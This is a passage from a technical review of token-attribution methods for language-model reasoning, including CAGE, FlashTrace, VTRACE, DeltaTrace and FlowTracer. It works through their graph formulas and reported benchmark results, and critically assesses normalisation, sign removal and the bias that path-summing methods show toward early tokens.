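In Facts, the first of three datasets, the model lists three of nine claims from Wikipedia. Math consists of school word problems with the filler line "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. MoreHopQA has questions that require combining several facts.

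On Math, they measured coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences that receive a roughly equal share of the attribution. With four relevant sentences, an equal share is 25%, and any share between 12.5% and 37.5% counts. On all three datasets, they ran a deletion test that removes prompt sentences in order of their score and tracks the probability of the output. The RISE score is the area under the probability curve, so a lower score means the probability fell faster. The table shows some results for Qwen 3 8B.

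| Base attribution | Coverage on Math: row | CAGE | RISE on MoreHopQA: row | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × IG | 0.406 | 0.399 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| CLP | 0.423 | 0.446 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Perturbation | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

Across all models, CAGE had better coverage than row attribution in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gain averaged about 87% for perturbation and ReAGent, 15% for CLP and 6% for the two gradient methods.

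The coverage measure also has a serious flaw. In Walker and Ewetz's example, relevant and unrelated sentences alternate, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would get perfect coverage. With four relevant and three unrelated sentences, each would receive 14%, above the minimum of 12.5%. Summing over paths tends to spread attribution across more of the prompt, so coverage could rise even if CAGE were no better at telling relevant sentences from unrelated ones.

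The deletion test doesn't reward an even spread in this way. CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons, 60 with RISE and 60 with MAS. MAS is a variant that also checks whether the size of each score matches the effect of removing the sentence. The average improvement was 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets. This is strong evidence that including generated sentences improves the ranking on this test. But the choice of base attribution often mattered more. On MoreHopQA, row attribution with CLP scored 0.249, much better than CAGE with IG at 0.361 (lower is better).

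Walker and Ewetz also removed the constraints on A, using 100 MoreHopQA questions. The table gives RISE scores.

| Model and base attribution | Row attribution | CAGE, raw scores | CAGE, negatives removed | CAGE, negatives removed and rows sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.186 |
| Qwen 3 8B, attention × IG | 0.364 | 0.354 | 0.346 | 0.351 |
| Qwen 3 14B, perturbation | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.139 |

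The paper concludes that both constraints, normalising rows and removing negative values, are essential. The results support this for row normalisation with perturbation scores. These scores are changes in log-probability and can be far larger than 1, so their products explode along long walks. With attention × IG, normalising the rows made the score slightly worse. Removing negative values alone hardly changed anything. The experiment did not test normalising the rows while keeping the signs, which would have been the most useful comparison.

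### FlashTrace stops after one hop

CAGE needs a base score for every pair of generated and earlier tokens, which is expensive for long reasoning. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, saves time by treating many target tokens as one. It measures contributions in the same way as Ferrando and colleagues' ALTI, by how close a source's vector is to the full output. But it first adds up the vectors that a source contributes to all tokens in the target span. The vector v_j that a head would write from source j is the same for every target, and only the attention weight differs:

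Σ_i A_ij v_j = v_j Σ_i A_ij.

FlashTrace therefore computes each source vector once, however long the span is. For 5,000 generated tokens, it took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for information flow routes, the fastest alternative. The drawback is that contributions to different target tokens can cancel, so a source that pushes two of them in opposite directions may appear to have no effect.

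To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace works in hops. The first hop divides the answer's attribution among prompt and reasoning tokens. The next hop takes the reasoning tokens as its target, weighted by the scores they have just received, and divides their share in the same way. If w⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the prompt scores from hop k and ρ_k is the share that this hop leaves on reasoning tokens, the final score is

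w⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀ w⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁ w⁽²⁾ + ...

Pan and colleagues stop after w⁽¹⁾ in all their experiments because they found that one recursive hop was usually enough. Apart from how the edges are measured, this gives the same sum, A + A², as CAGE's printed formula for a single token. If each line in the apple problem depended only on the one before, this sum would reach the line "4 × 12 = 48" but not the 12 in the prompt. Any attribution still on reasoning tokens after the last hop is lost. If 90% of the attribution is on reasoning tokens after the first hop, and 80% of that is still on them after the second, 72% never reaches the prompt.

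This matters less for a ranking if the missing part would have gone to the same prompt tokens. On MoreHopQA, Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately and forms the full product. The full version had a better RISE score, 0.116 compared with 0.128, but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. The two versions differ in both the number of steps and whether they merge tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. Most responses in this dataset also have at most a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

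On tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace found far more of the relevant text than earlier methods did. With four assignments in a row, its recovery rate was 76%, compared with 25% for the next best method. But on the same task it did slightly worse than information flow routes on RISE, a deletion test where lower scores are better (0.110 versus 0.102).

*Tokengeist* (2026) uses a similar recursion to trace attributions through conversations with AI agents. Its recursion depth is adjustable, and a depth of 1 gives direct attribution.

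### VTRACE's edges and its sum over paths

Yuan and colleagues return to the full sum over paths with VTRACE, a method for models that take both images and text. Unlike CAGE, VTRACE gets its edges from the model's hidden states in one pass over the finished response, so it doesn't have to run a base attribution for each generated token.

Let a_i be the attention output that a layer adds to token i, and let f_jᵖ be the vector Bᵖh_j that head p would write if it read only token j. In the row-reads-column form, the edge weight is

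W_ij = (1/L) Σ_l max(0, Σ_p Aᵖ_ij ⟨f_jᵖ, a_i⟩) / ‖a_i‖,

where l runs over the L layers and the angle brackets denote the inner product. In each layer, this measures how far the source's contribution points in the direction of the total update. If the update points along (1, 0) and the source contributes (3, 4), the weight is 3. If the source contributes (−3, 4), the weight is zero. Opposite contributions from two heads in a layer cancel, as they should, but contributions from different layers cannot, because VTRACE removes negative values before it averages the layers. Averaging the layers also brings in the impossible walks described in the first section.

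For each image or prompt token, VTRACE subtracts the average vector for that kind of token from f_jᵖ. Image patches have a lot in common, and the subtraction leaves what is specific to each. This helps find the patch that stands out, but it can hide information that all patches share. If a picture is blue all over and the question is about its colour, the patches contribute nearly the same vector, and the subtraction removes most of it.

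VTRACE then divides W by its largest entry and computes the resolvent sum

R = gŴ + g²Ŵ² + ... = (I − gŴ)⁻¹ − I,

where Ŵ is the rescaled matrix. The rescaling changes the effective discount. In the four-token example, the largest weight is 0.8, so g = 0.5 on the rescaled matrix is the same as g = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 on the original one. The scores become

- token 1: 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.625² × 0.48 = 0.250
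- token 2: 0.625 × 0.3 + 0.625² × 0.12 = 0.234

Without the rescaling, g = 0.5 ranked token 2 first, so dividing by the largest weight reverses the order again. VTRACE's default of g = 1 would be equivalent to g = 1.25 on the original matrix, which would increase the weight of longer walks instead of reducing it.

The largest weight in the graph can change which evidence ranks highest for an answer even if it isn't on a route to the target. Suppose the graph contained another edge of weight 1.6 between two tokens with no route to token 4. The effective discount for g = 0.5 would fall to 0.3125, and token 2 would rank first again, with 0.105 compared with 0.078.

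### From pairs of tokens to one ranking

R gives a score to every pair of tokens. To rank single tokens, VTRACE multiplies what a token receives by what it sends to the chosen part of the response:

u_r = (1 + In_r) × Out_r.

Out_r is the total influence of token r on the target tokens, and In_r is the total influence of all earlier tokens on r. The product sums every walk that ends at the target and either starts at r or passes through it. A token can therefore get credit for information it only relays.

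The four-token example shows the effect if the prompt tokens can attend to each other, as they can in VTRACE but not in CAGE. If token 2 attends to token 1 with weight 0.4 and g stays at 0.5 on the rescaled matrix, new walks lead from token 1 through token 2 to the target, with a total weight of 0.25 × 0.234 = 0.059. Both tokens gain this amount, token 1 because the walks start there and token 2 because they pass through it, so their scores rise to 0.309 and 0.293. The scores of different tokens therefore overlap and aren't shares of a fixed total.

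The last step deals with an imbalance between images and text. Yuan and colleagues found that existing methods put very few image patches among the highest-ranked tokens, even when the question was about the image. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but neither information flow routes nor FlashTrace ranked any image patches in the top ten. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question filled much of the ranking.

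To correct this, VTRACE masks all image tokens, then all prompt text, then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. It divides the joint effect between image and text by their Shapley values:

φ_image = ½(D_image + D_both − D_text),

and likewise for text. If the three drops are 2 for the image, 5 for the text and 8 for both, the image gets 2.5 and the text 5.5. VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by one factor, so that they make up 2.5/8 = 31% of the total. The order within the image and within the text stays the same. This calibration is the only part of VTRACE that uses the probability of the model's output. If the image or the text gets a Shapley value of zero or less, VTRACE skips it.

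### Results on visual reasoning

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six benchmarks, which range from general questions about pictures to geometry and logic puzzles. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, wrote out its reasoning for each question. The deletion test blurred image patches and replaced prompt words in order of their score, and the insertion test started with all of them removed and restored them in the same order. A good ranking gives a low area under the curve for deletion and a high one for insertion. The table gives VTRACE's RISE scores for image and text tokens ranked together, with the best result of any other method in each case.

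| Benchmark | Insertion: best other | VTRACE | Deletion: best other | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.204 | 0.180 |
| MathVista | 0.574 | 0.647 | 0.241 | 0.178 |
| MMMU | 0.629 | 0.660 | 0.178 | 0.159 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.584 | 0.619 | 0.212 | 0.181 |
| MathVerse | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.530 | 0.571 | 0.255 | 0.207 |

VTRACE came first in every comparison, and FlashTrace came second in all but one. On average, VTRACE improved insertion by 7.1% and deletion by 18.0%. It also led by 6.8% and 9.3% when only image patches counted, a setting where the calibration has no effect. It led for both correct and incorrect answers, which is useful because people often want to trace wrong answers. On three other models, VTRACE won most comparisons but not all. For example, attention rollout was slightly better at restoring image patches with InternVL3.5-8B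 on VisualPuzzles.

Removing one component at a time shows where the improvement comes from.

| Version | Image only: insertion | Deletion | Image and text: insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| No subtraction of averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| No sum over paths | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| No calibration | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

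The sum over paths has by far the largest effect, but part of that effect may come from the weakness of VTRACE's direct weights. Their insertion score of 0.470 is below the average for information flow routes on the six benchmarks, about 0.54. Summing over paths might improve the score less if the direct weights were better.

Yuan and colleagues also varied g and found that VTRACE did best at g = 1. When they applied the same sum to the weights from information flow routes, the best value was around 0.5. The two values aren't directly comparable because each matrix has its own largest weight, but they show that a g that works for one kind of edge can't be carried over to another.

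The most striking example is a model's description of a picture of an officer, in which the reasoning mentioned "wearing" and "badge". The patch showing the officer's cap ranked 164th out of 176 by direct influence on the answer. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd, so the many weaker paths together contributed more than the strongest one. However, this is a single, chosen picture, and the ablation compares the full sum with direct weights, not with the strongest path, so it doesn't show how often the weaker paths make such a difference.

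Longer walks also generally move credit from the text to the image. In a separate analysis, the image received 0.7% of the credit for an answer when only direct edges counted, 1.6% with walks of up to two steps, 6.2% with up to eight and 8.5% with all of them. Yuan and colleagues interpret the added credit as reflecting visual evidence that shorter sums leave out. Rankings from longer walks did better on their tests, which supports that view. But a sum over paths can also favour distant tokens just because more routes lead back to them. The tests also keep the written response fixed, so they can't confirm that the influence travelled through its words.

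VTRACE was also tested on four more pictures by blurring one patch at a time and measuring how far the likelihood of the response fell. The 20% of patches that VTRACE ranked highest accounted for more of the total fall than any other method's top 20% in two pictures, tied in the third, and accounted for less than AttnLRP's in the fourth.

Once VTRACE has built the matrix, explaining any part of a response takes little extra time. The median time was 0.24 seconds for one target and 0.26 seconds for all generated tokens. Yuan and colleagues also used the scores in reinforcement learning, giving 1.5 times the usual weight to the 40% of response tokens with the highest scores. This raised a smaller model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.99 to 65.27. Without a run that gives the extra weight to random tokens, it's hard to say how much of this gain depends on the scores being right.

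### What normalisation does to a score

Row normalisation turns scores into shares and discards their size. Suppose removing one prompt sentence lowers the log-probability of a generated sentence by 6, and removing another lowers it by 2. For a second generated sentence, the drops are 0.03 and 0.01. In CAGE, both rows become 0.75 and 0.25. The second generated sentence barely depended on the prompt, perhaps because it was a stock phrase the model would have written anyway, but it passes on as much influence as the first. Normalisation also turns small random differences in its scores into large edge weights.

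For the same reason, CAGE's prompt scores don't show how much the prompt mattered overall. They sum to 1 even if the model recalls an answer from its training and hardly uses the prompt, so they can show only how much each part of the prompt mattered relative to the others. An extra node for what the model would have written without the context could account for the remaining influence, but CAGE doesn't have one.

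VTRACE divides all weights by a single number, which keeps the differences between rows, so a token that receives little from its sources also passes on little. But its scores have no fixed total and depend on the largest weight in the graph, so a score of 0.25 for one response can't be compared with 0.25 for another.

### Opposing evidence disappears

CAGE, FlashTrace and VTRACE all set negative values to zero when they compute their edges. A prompt sentence that made the answer less likely then looks the same as one that had no effect.

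Removing negative edges also distorts the positive scores. In the four-token example, suppose that token 2 counts against token 3, with a weight of −0.2 instead of 0.2. Token 2's total influence on token 4 is then 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.18, and token 1's is still 0.58. CAGE removes the −0.2 and rescales the row, so token 3 depends entirely on token 1. This overstates both scores, giving 0.70 for token 1 and 0.30 for token 2.

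Two negative edges in a row can produce positive influence. Suppose a model writes a mistaken line and corrects it later. If a prompt sentence counted against the mistaken line, and that line counted against the final answer, the sentence supported the answer along this path. Edge weights of −0.5 and −0.4 multiply to a contribution of +0.2. A graph without negative edges doesn't include this path.

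Walker and Ewetz remove negative values because signs flip along a chain, scores cancel, and in one of their examples the totals exploded. But cancellation is correct when two influences oppose each other, and the totals exploded because the rows were not normalised. Dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values, which the ablation did not test, would prevent the explosion and keep the signs. A signed sum over walks can't be larger in magnitude than the same sum with all weights made positive, so the absolute prompt scores for one token would add up to at most 1.

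*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the signs differently. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the tokens of interest masked, and divides the measured difference in log-probability among those tokens. It does this by working backward through the network, splitting the change in each operation's output among its inputs. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product rises by 1.3, from 0.2 to 1.5. The weight's share is its change times the average value, 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the value's share is its change times the average weight, 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. The shares add up to 1.3. Because every step preserves the total, the final scores, positive and negative, sum to the measured difference.

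This fixes the scale as well as the signs. If masking the prompt hardly changes the response, the scores sum to almost 0, whereas CAGE's would still sum to 1 for each output token. DeltaTrace also doesn't need to chain scores through the reasoning, because it usually explains the whole response. In the apple problem, the 12 gets credit for its effect on "4 × 12 = 48", which is part of the target. But DeltaTrace gives one number per prompt token, without the routes that a graph provides, and that number depends on what replaces the masked tokens.

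On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had a better (lower) RISE score than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, including MATH (0.232 versus 0.349) and MoreHopQA (0.070 versus 0.128). FlashTrace did better on all three tasks that ask for several separate items from a long text. The signs can't explain the whole difference, because DeltaTrace also accounts for changes in the attention weights, which FlashTrace holds fixed. For the MAS scores, Liang and colleagues removed negative values only from the finished scores, after opposing effects inside the network had already cancelled.

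## FlowTracer: keeping only the influence that reaches the answer

FlowTracer, which Dong and colleagues published in June 2026, ranks the tokens of a model's response by how much influence they carry from the question to the answer, whereas CAGE and VTRACE mainly rank parts of the prompt. When a model learns from its own attempts at a problem, FlowTracer's scores determine which tokens of an attempt get the most weight.

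### From attention to a conserved flow

FlowTracer averages the attention of all heads in roughly the middle third of the layers to get a token graph A without self-loops. This averaging loses the order of the layers. The target is the box where the model must write its final answer.

Each token i then gets a potential h(i), the total weight of all paths from i to the answer. The answer itself has a potential of 1, and the others follow from

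h(i) = Σ_k A_ki h(k),

where k runs over all tokens after i. A single pass backwards from the answer therefore gives every potential. FlowTracer uses them to rescale the edges:

P_ki = A_ki h(k) / h(i).

The rescaled weights leaving any token sum to 1, because Σ_k A_ki h(k) / h(i) = h(i) / h(i) = 1.

Finally, a virtual source divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens. Every token passes on all it receives, in the proportions P, so the whole unit arrives at the answer. Unlike attention flow, FlowTracer sets no capacities, so computing the flow takes only a second pass, this time forwards.

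This rescaling is known as Doob's h-transform, which conditions a random walk on reaching a target. The algebra still works here, even though attention weights aren't probabilities for a forward walk. Along a path from i to the answer, all the potentials cancel except the 1/h(i) at the start, so each path gets a share of i's flow proportional to the product of its original weights.

Suppose tokens 1 and 2 are the question, token 3 is an intermediate step, token 4 is an aside that no later token attends to, and token 5 is the answer. Token 3 attends to tokens 1 and 2 with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and token 4 attends to them with weights 0.1 and 0.9. The answer attends to token 3 with weight 0.8 and to token 2 with weight 0.2.

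| Token | Potential h | Flow with original weights | Flow with rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (question) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 (question) | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 (working) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 (aside) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 (answer) | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the original weights, the aside receives as much flow as the working. Rescaling cuts off the aside and sends its share along the routes that reach the answer. In a real model, softmax weights are never exactly zero, so dead ends still receive a little flow. If the answer shifted 0.01 of its attention from token 3 to token 4, the aside would receive about 0.02.

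Some dead ends in this graph may matter a great deal to the answer. In "4 × 12 = 48", the state at the equals sign predicts the number after it, so it probably attends to the 4 and the 12. If later tokens attend to "48" but not to the equals sign, FlowTracer gives the equals sign almost no flow, although the model did the calculation there. The result was passed on as the generated token "48", and a graph of attention weights leaves out that step.

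### Counting the flow twice

Dong and colleagues score each token by its throughput, the flow that comes in plus the flow that goes out:

τ(k) = f(k) + Σ_j P_jk f(k).

The weights P_jk leaving token k sum to 1, so the second term, the outflow, also equals f(k). Throughput is therefore 2f(k) for every token before the answer, and adding the outflow can't change their ranking. In the example, token 3 goes from 0.64 to 1.29 and the aside stays at zero. The score doesn't combine two separate properties, such as how much information a token gathers and how much it passes on.

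### Equal shares for every question token

The two question tokens in the example have potentials of 0.72 and 0.28 but the same flow, because the initial unit is divided equally between them. Flow is conserved, so each question token's full share reaches the answer, however weakly the answer depends on that token.

The ranking gets worse when question tokens read one another. Suppose token 2 also reads token 1 with a weight of 0.5. This raises the potential of token 1 to 0.86, because it has an extra route to the answer. But some of its flow passes through token 2, whose total flow rises to 0.58 while token 1 stays at 0.50. Token 1 now ranks below token 2 despite having three times its potential. The first question token can never rank above any other question token, because it has no earlier token to receive flow from. For ranking question tokens, h would be the more sensible score.

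This may be one reason why FlowTracer finished mid-table when Yuan and colleagues used it to rank image and prompt tokens.

Equal shares also affect the scores of response tokens, because a filler word in the question influences their ranking as much as a number does. If the source gave each question token a share proportional to its potential, the working in the example would score 0.80 instead of 0.64. A response token's score would then be proportional to the weight of all paths from the question to it, multiplied by the weight of all paths from it to the answer, which is close to VTRACE's product of incoming and outgoing influence.

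### Blocking the high-flow tokens

To test the scores, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base solve 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They cut each response at a random point, blocked attention to 20% of the tokens before the cut, and let the model write the rest again. They blocked the tokens with the highest flow, those with the lowest, or a random selection.

| Blocked tokens | Answer changes | Correctness reverses |
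|---|---|---|
| High flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Low flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

In one problem, Julie has read 36 pages of a 120-page book and wants to read half of the rest. The response was cut off just before it would have repeated that 84 pages remained. The model then wrote that 120 pages were left and answered 120 when the high-flow tokens were blocked, but reached the correct answer of 42 by a different route when the low-flow tokens were blocked.

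The ordering is clear on both measures, but the first column probably overstates the effect. A correct answer that changes to a different number counts as a reversal, so the other changes, at least 31% of all cases in the high-flow row, must be from one wrong answer to another, unless the measure also counts changes of format. The model was already getting many of these problems wrong, and its answers to them may be unstable anyway. Reversals are the better measure, but they include wrong answers that became right, so the 14.9% reversal rate isn't the loss of accuracy.

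It is less clear what makes the high-flow tokens special. Many are punctuation marks and newlines, and Dong and colleagues also list numbers, variables and operators on their conference poster. The experiment doesn't compare them with tokens chosen by raw attention or with tokens of the same type. High-flow tokens tend to receive a lot of attention, and blocking them shifts that attention to other tokens. This could disrupt the model even if the blocked tokens carried little information. Blocking an equal number of low-flow newlines, or the tokens with the highest column sums in the same matrix, would show whether tracing paths to the answer adds anything.

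*How Much, Then Where* (2026) includes such a control. It proposes a way to divide credit among the tokens of an AI agent's actions, and tests it by replacing tokens with high or low scores. The agent's success rate differed by 13.7 percentage points between the two cases. When the tokens compared were equally probable under the model, the difference was still 10.2 points, so probability explained only part of the effect. The paper also warns that matching tokens by probability or part of speech can't remove every difference in meaning.

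FlowTracer's masking test is also a limited measure of indirect influence. As Dong and colleagues describe it, the block stops information from passing directly from the masked tokens to the new text. But other tokens before the cut can still hold information they absorbed from the masked ones, and it can reach the new text through them. The test therefore mainly measures how much the new text depends on attending directly to the masked tokens.

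### Using the scores in training

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes several responses to each problem. A response gets a positive signal if it scores above the group's average and a negative one if it scores below. Standard GRPO applies this signal equally to every token. Dong and colleagues multiply the signal, whether positive or negative, by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow.

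They compared this with giving the same extra weight to random tokens, or to tokens with high entropy (where the model was most uncertain), large gradients, strong correlations with other tokens, or high attention. The attention baseline comes from *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, which uses the average attention a token receives from later tokens to find tokens with broad influence. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with responses of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens.

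| Extra weight for | Qwen3-4B, 1K | Qwen3-4B, 8K | Qwen3-8B, 1K | Qwen3-8B, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tokens (GRPO) | 37.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| Random | 37.2 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 50.9 |
| High entropy | 37.3 | 44.5 | 40.5 | 49.2 |
| Gradient | 36.7 | 46.3 | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| Correlation | 37.2 | 44.5 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| Attention | 38.6 | 47.2 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| FlowTracer | 39.4 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 52.5 |

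FlowTracer came first in every setting. It also beat two methods that use a language model to judge the reasoning; these scored 41.4 and 41.0 on Qwen3-8B with short responses. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 63.2%. Random weighting reached 55.0%, so the choice of tokens accounts for about 8 of the 10.6 points. Two Llama models gained 1.4 and 1.1 points, from very low starting scores.

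The most important comparison for a graph method is with direct attention. FlowTracer beats it by 0.8 to 2.1 points, and direct attention alone achieves between a quarter and two-thirds of FlowTracer's gain over GRPO. The lead over direct attention can't be attributed to path tracing alone, because the two methods also process the attention weights differently.

It's hard to tell how much of the lead is noise, since the tables don't include the spread across training runs. On Qwen3-8B, high-entropy weighting scored 8.1 on the AIME 2025 competition problems in one comparison and 10.5 in another. Some of the baseline figures also look like copying errors. On Qwen3-4B, the correlation method's five benchmark scores are identical to those of random weighting for short responses and to those of high-entropy weighting for long ones. The published training curves don't resolve the uncertainty, because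 their smoothing method only allows them to rise.

FlowTracer requires one more forward pass per batch of responses, which slightly increases training time. The increase for Qwen3-4B was 2.2% with short responses and 4.5% with long ones. For Qwen3-8B, it was 2.1% and 4.0%.

### What the ablations add

The best evidence for the ranking is that reversing it makes training less effective. On Qwen3-8B with short responses, plain GRPO averaged 39.4. Giving extra weight to the top 40% of tokens raised the average to 43.4, while giving it to the bottom 40% lowered the average to 37.8. A gap this large suggests that the ranking captures something useful for training.

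But the method is sensitive to its settings. Choosing the top 20% or 60% of tokens gave 40.1 and 40.2, less than direct attention achieved with 40%. On Qwen3-4B, raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.8 reduced the average from 39.4 to 37.8, and raising it to 2 reduced the average to 33.3. Dong and colleagues report these comparisons on the same benchmarks as their main results, so the chosen settings may partly fit those benchmarks. They kept the other settings fixed for the baselines, which may do better with a different share of tokens.

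Ranking tokens by their flow worked better than weighting them in proportion to it. Proportional weighting lowered the average on Qwen3-4B to 28.7, compared with 37.1 for plain GRPO. A few tokens carry most of the flow, so they dominated the updates. Taking the logarithm of the flow first brought the average back up to 37.4, still well below the result of the simple top-40% rule.

Dong and colleagues also split the tokens into structural delimiters and content tokens, and gave extra weight to the 40% with the highest flow in each group. Weighting only delimiters gave a score of 38.8 and weighting only content tokens gave 37.6, so high-flow delimiters provided about three-quarters of the full gain. They did not test randomly chosen delimiters, so the gain could come from emphasising delimiters in general, with little added by selecting them by flow.

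Changing the format of the answer inside the box hardly affected which tokens ranked in the top 40%. The overlap with the original set was between 93% and 100%. Dong and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of robustness, but a ranking that hardly depended on the target would give the same result. Moving the target to an unrelated sentence would distinguish between these explanations.

### Does better training mean a better attribution?

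A training gain over random and reversed weighting is evidence that the scores contain information about where learning signals help. But the scores could contain that information without correctly measuring influence on the answer.

Suppose the model copies a number from the question with a probability of 0.99, and the answer depends entirely on it. An accurate attribution gives this token a high score. But the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is one minus its probability, here only 0.01, so multiplying it by 1.5 changes almost nothing. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the gradient is 0.5, and the same extra weight has fifty times the effect. Training results therefore depend mostly on the attribution scores of tokens the model was unsure about, and errors in the scores of tokens it was confident about can go unnoticed.

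Even when FlowTracer correctly identifies the tokens that influenced an answer, giving them more weight in training can do harm. If a response goes wrong only in its last step, the sound earlier steps may have strongly influenced the wrong answer, and FlowTracer then increases the penalty on them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that rewards based only on the final answer can't always separate sound steps from faulty ones. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) proposes the opposite rule for its own measure, giving smaller weights to tokens with higher counterfactual sensitivity.

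Some researchers have tied training gains more closely to the model they want to explain. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) train a student model to predict a teacher's outputs and judge an explanation by how much it improves the student's accuracy. The student sees explanations only during training, so they can't give away the test answers. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) uses a similar set-up for translation but also supplies explanations during the test. Raw attention and Value Zeroing raised the student's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the teacher's translations, by 20 to 30 points. Part of that gain may come from information the explanations reveal about the translation, since they are computed using the teacher's output. FlowTracer's benchmarks measure whether the trained model answers correctly,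 so they don't test whether FlowTracer's scores describe the model that produced them.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) checks its scores more directly. Besides comparing training results with those from random weights, it uses counterfactual tests to identify the tokens that affect the outcome and measures how many of them its scores rank near the top. Dong and colleagues' masking experiment is the closest equivalent for FlowTracer, but it blocks a fifth of the tokens at once, so it can't show whether the ranking within that fifth is right.

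## Why sums over all paths favour early tokens

Rollout, attention flow, CAGE, VTRACE and FlowTracer all combine every route from a source token to a target. Under a causal mask, information can only move forwards, so an early token has more tokens between it and the target, and therefore many more routes. A score that adds up routes can rank tokens by their position, regardless of their content.

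### Counting the routes

In a layered graph with L layers, a route from token s to token t takes one step per layer, and each step either stays at the same position or moves to a later one. The steps must cover t − s positions in total, and the number of ways to divide these positions among L steps is the binomial coefficient C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1). With 28 layers, the previous token has 28 routes to the target, one for each layer at which the move can happen, while a token 100 positions back has about 3 × 10²⁷ routes.

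Jin and colleagues prove what this does to three scores when every edge has the same weight c:

- Rollout gives each route the weight c^L, so its score is c^L times the number of routes. This grows like the distance to the power L − 1.
- Attention flow gives c(t − s + 1), as explained earlier, so it grows linearly with distance.
- Effective resistance also favours distant tokens, at a rate close to that of flow.

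Effective resistance treats each edge as a wire whose conductance is its weight. It is the minimum of Σ f²/c, summed over edges, when one unit of current travels from s to t, where f and c are the current and conductance of each edge. Adding wires in parallel lowers the resistance, so the score is its reciprocal. Splitting the current equally among the t − s + 1 separate routes that carry the maximum flow gives a sum of L/(c(t − s + 1)), so the resistance is at most that. All the current has to leave the source through t − s + 1 edges, which alone contribute at least 1/(c(t − s + 1)). The score therefore lies between c(t − s + 1)/L and c(t − s + 1).

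If all edges have equal weight, a token 100 positions back in a 28-layer model gets about 50 times the flow of the previous token and about 10²⁶ times its rollout score. Real rollout scores can't behave like this, because they sum to 1 for each target. Equal weights would make the row of token 200 sum to 100 times as much as the row of token 2, whereas every row of an attention matrix sums to 1. In rollout's graph, the residual connection also gives each token's edge to itself at least half of the total weight in its row. Equal weights are still a useful reference case because the tokens differ only in position, so any difference between their scores must come from the method.

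Some real graphs are close to the reference case. Jin and colleagues built graphs for two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, with each edge weighted by the size of the corresponding block of one layer's Jacobian. Replacing every weight with the same constant hardly changed the ranking by effective resistance (Spearman correlations of 0.99 and 0.98).

### The same growth on a token graph

A token graph has no layers to limit the length of a walk. Suppose that every token has an edge of weight a to every later token, and that the source is n positions before the target. A walk of k steps stops at k − 1 of the n − 1 tokens in between and has weight a^k. Adding up all walks gives

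Σ_k C(n − 1, k − 1) a^k = a(1 + a)^(n − 1).

Each additional token between the two multiplies the total by 1 + a, because every existing walk can either skip it or pass through it. For a = 0.05 and n = 100, the total is about 6.3, compared with a direct weight of 0.05. A discount only slows this growth. With g = 0.5, the total is 0.29, or 11.5 times the discounted direct weight.

By that distance, the target's row sums to at least 5. CAGE prevents such totals by normalising its rows, which makes its scores the probabilities of a backward walk. The scores therefore can't exceed 1, and each route gets less weight when there are more routes.

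Row normalisation bounds the scores, but some preference for early tokens remains. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the target is at position 301, and every generated token spreads its weight equally over all earlier tokens. Each prompt token then scores 1/100, while a generated token at position p scores 1/p. The earliest generated token therefore scores about three times as much as the latest, although both have the same direct weight in the target's row. The prompt tokens score equally because CAGE has no edges between them, so none gains extra paths through the others. VTRACE includes those edges and doesn't normalise its rows.

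### Uniform attention over three tokens

Rollout does normalise its rows, and it still favours early tokens. The simplest case is uniform causal attention, in which each token attends equally to itself and to everything before it. For three tokens, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With two such layers and no residual connections, the scores for token 3 are the average of these three rows:

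(11, 5, 2)/18 = (0.61, 0.28, 0.11).

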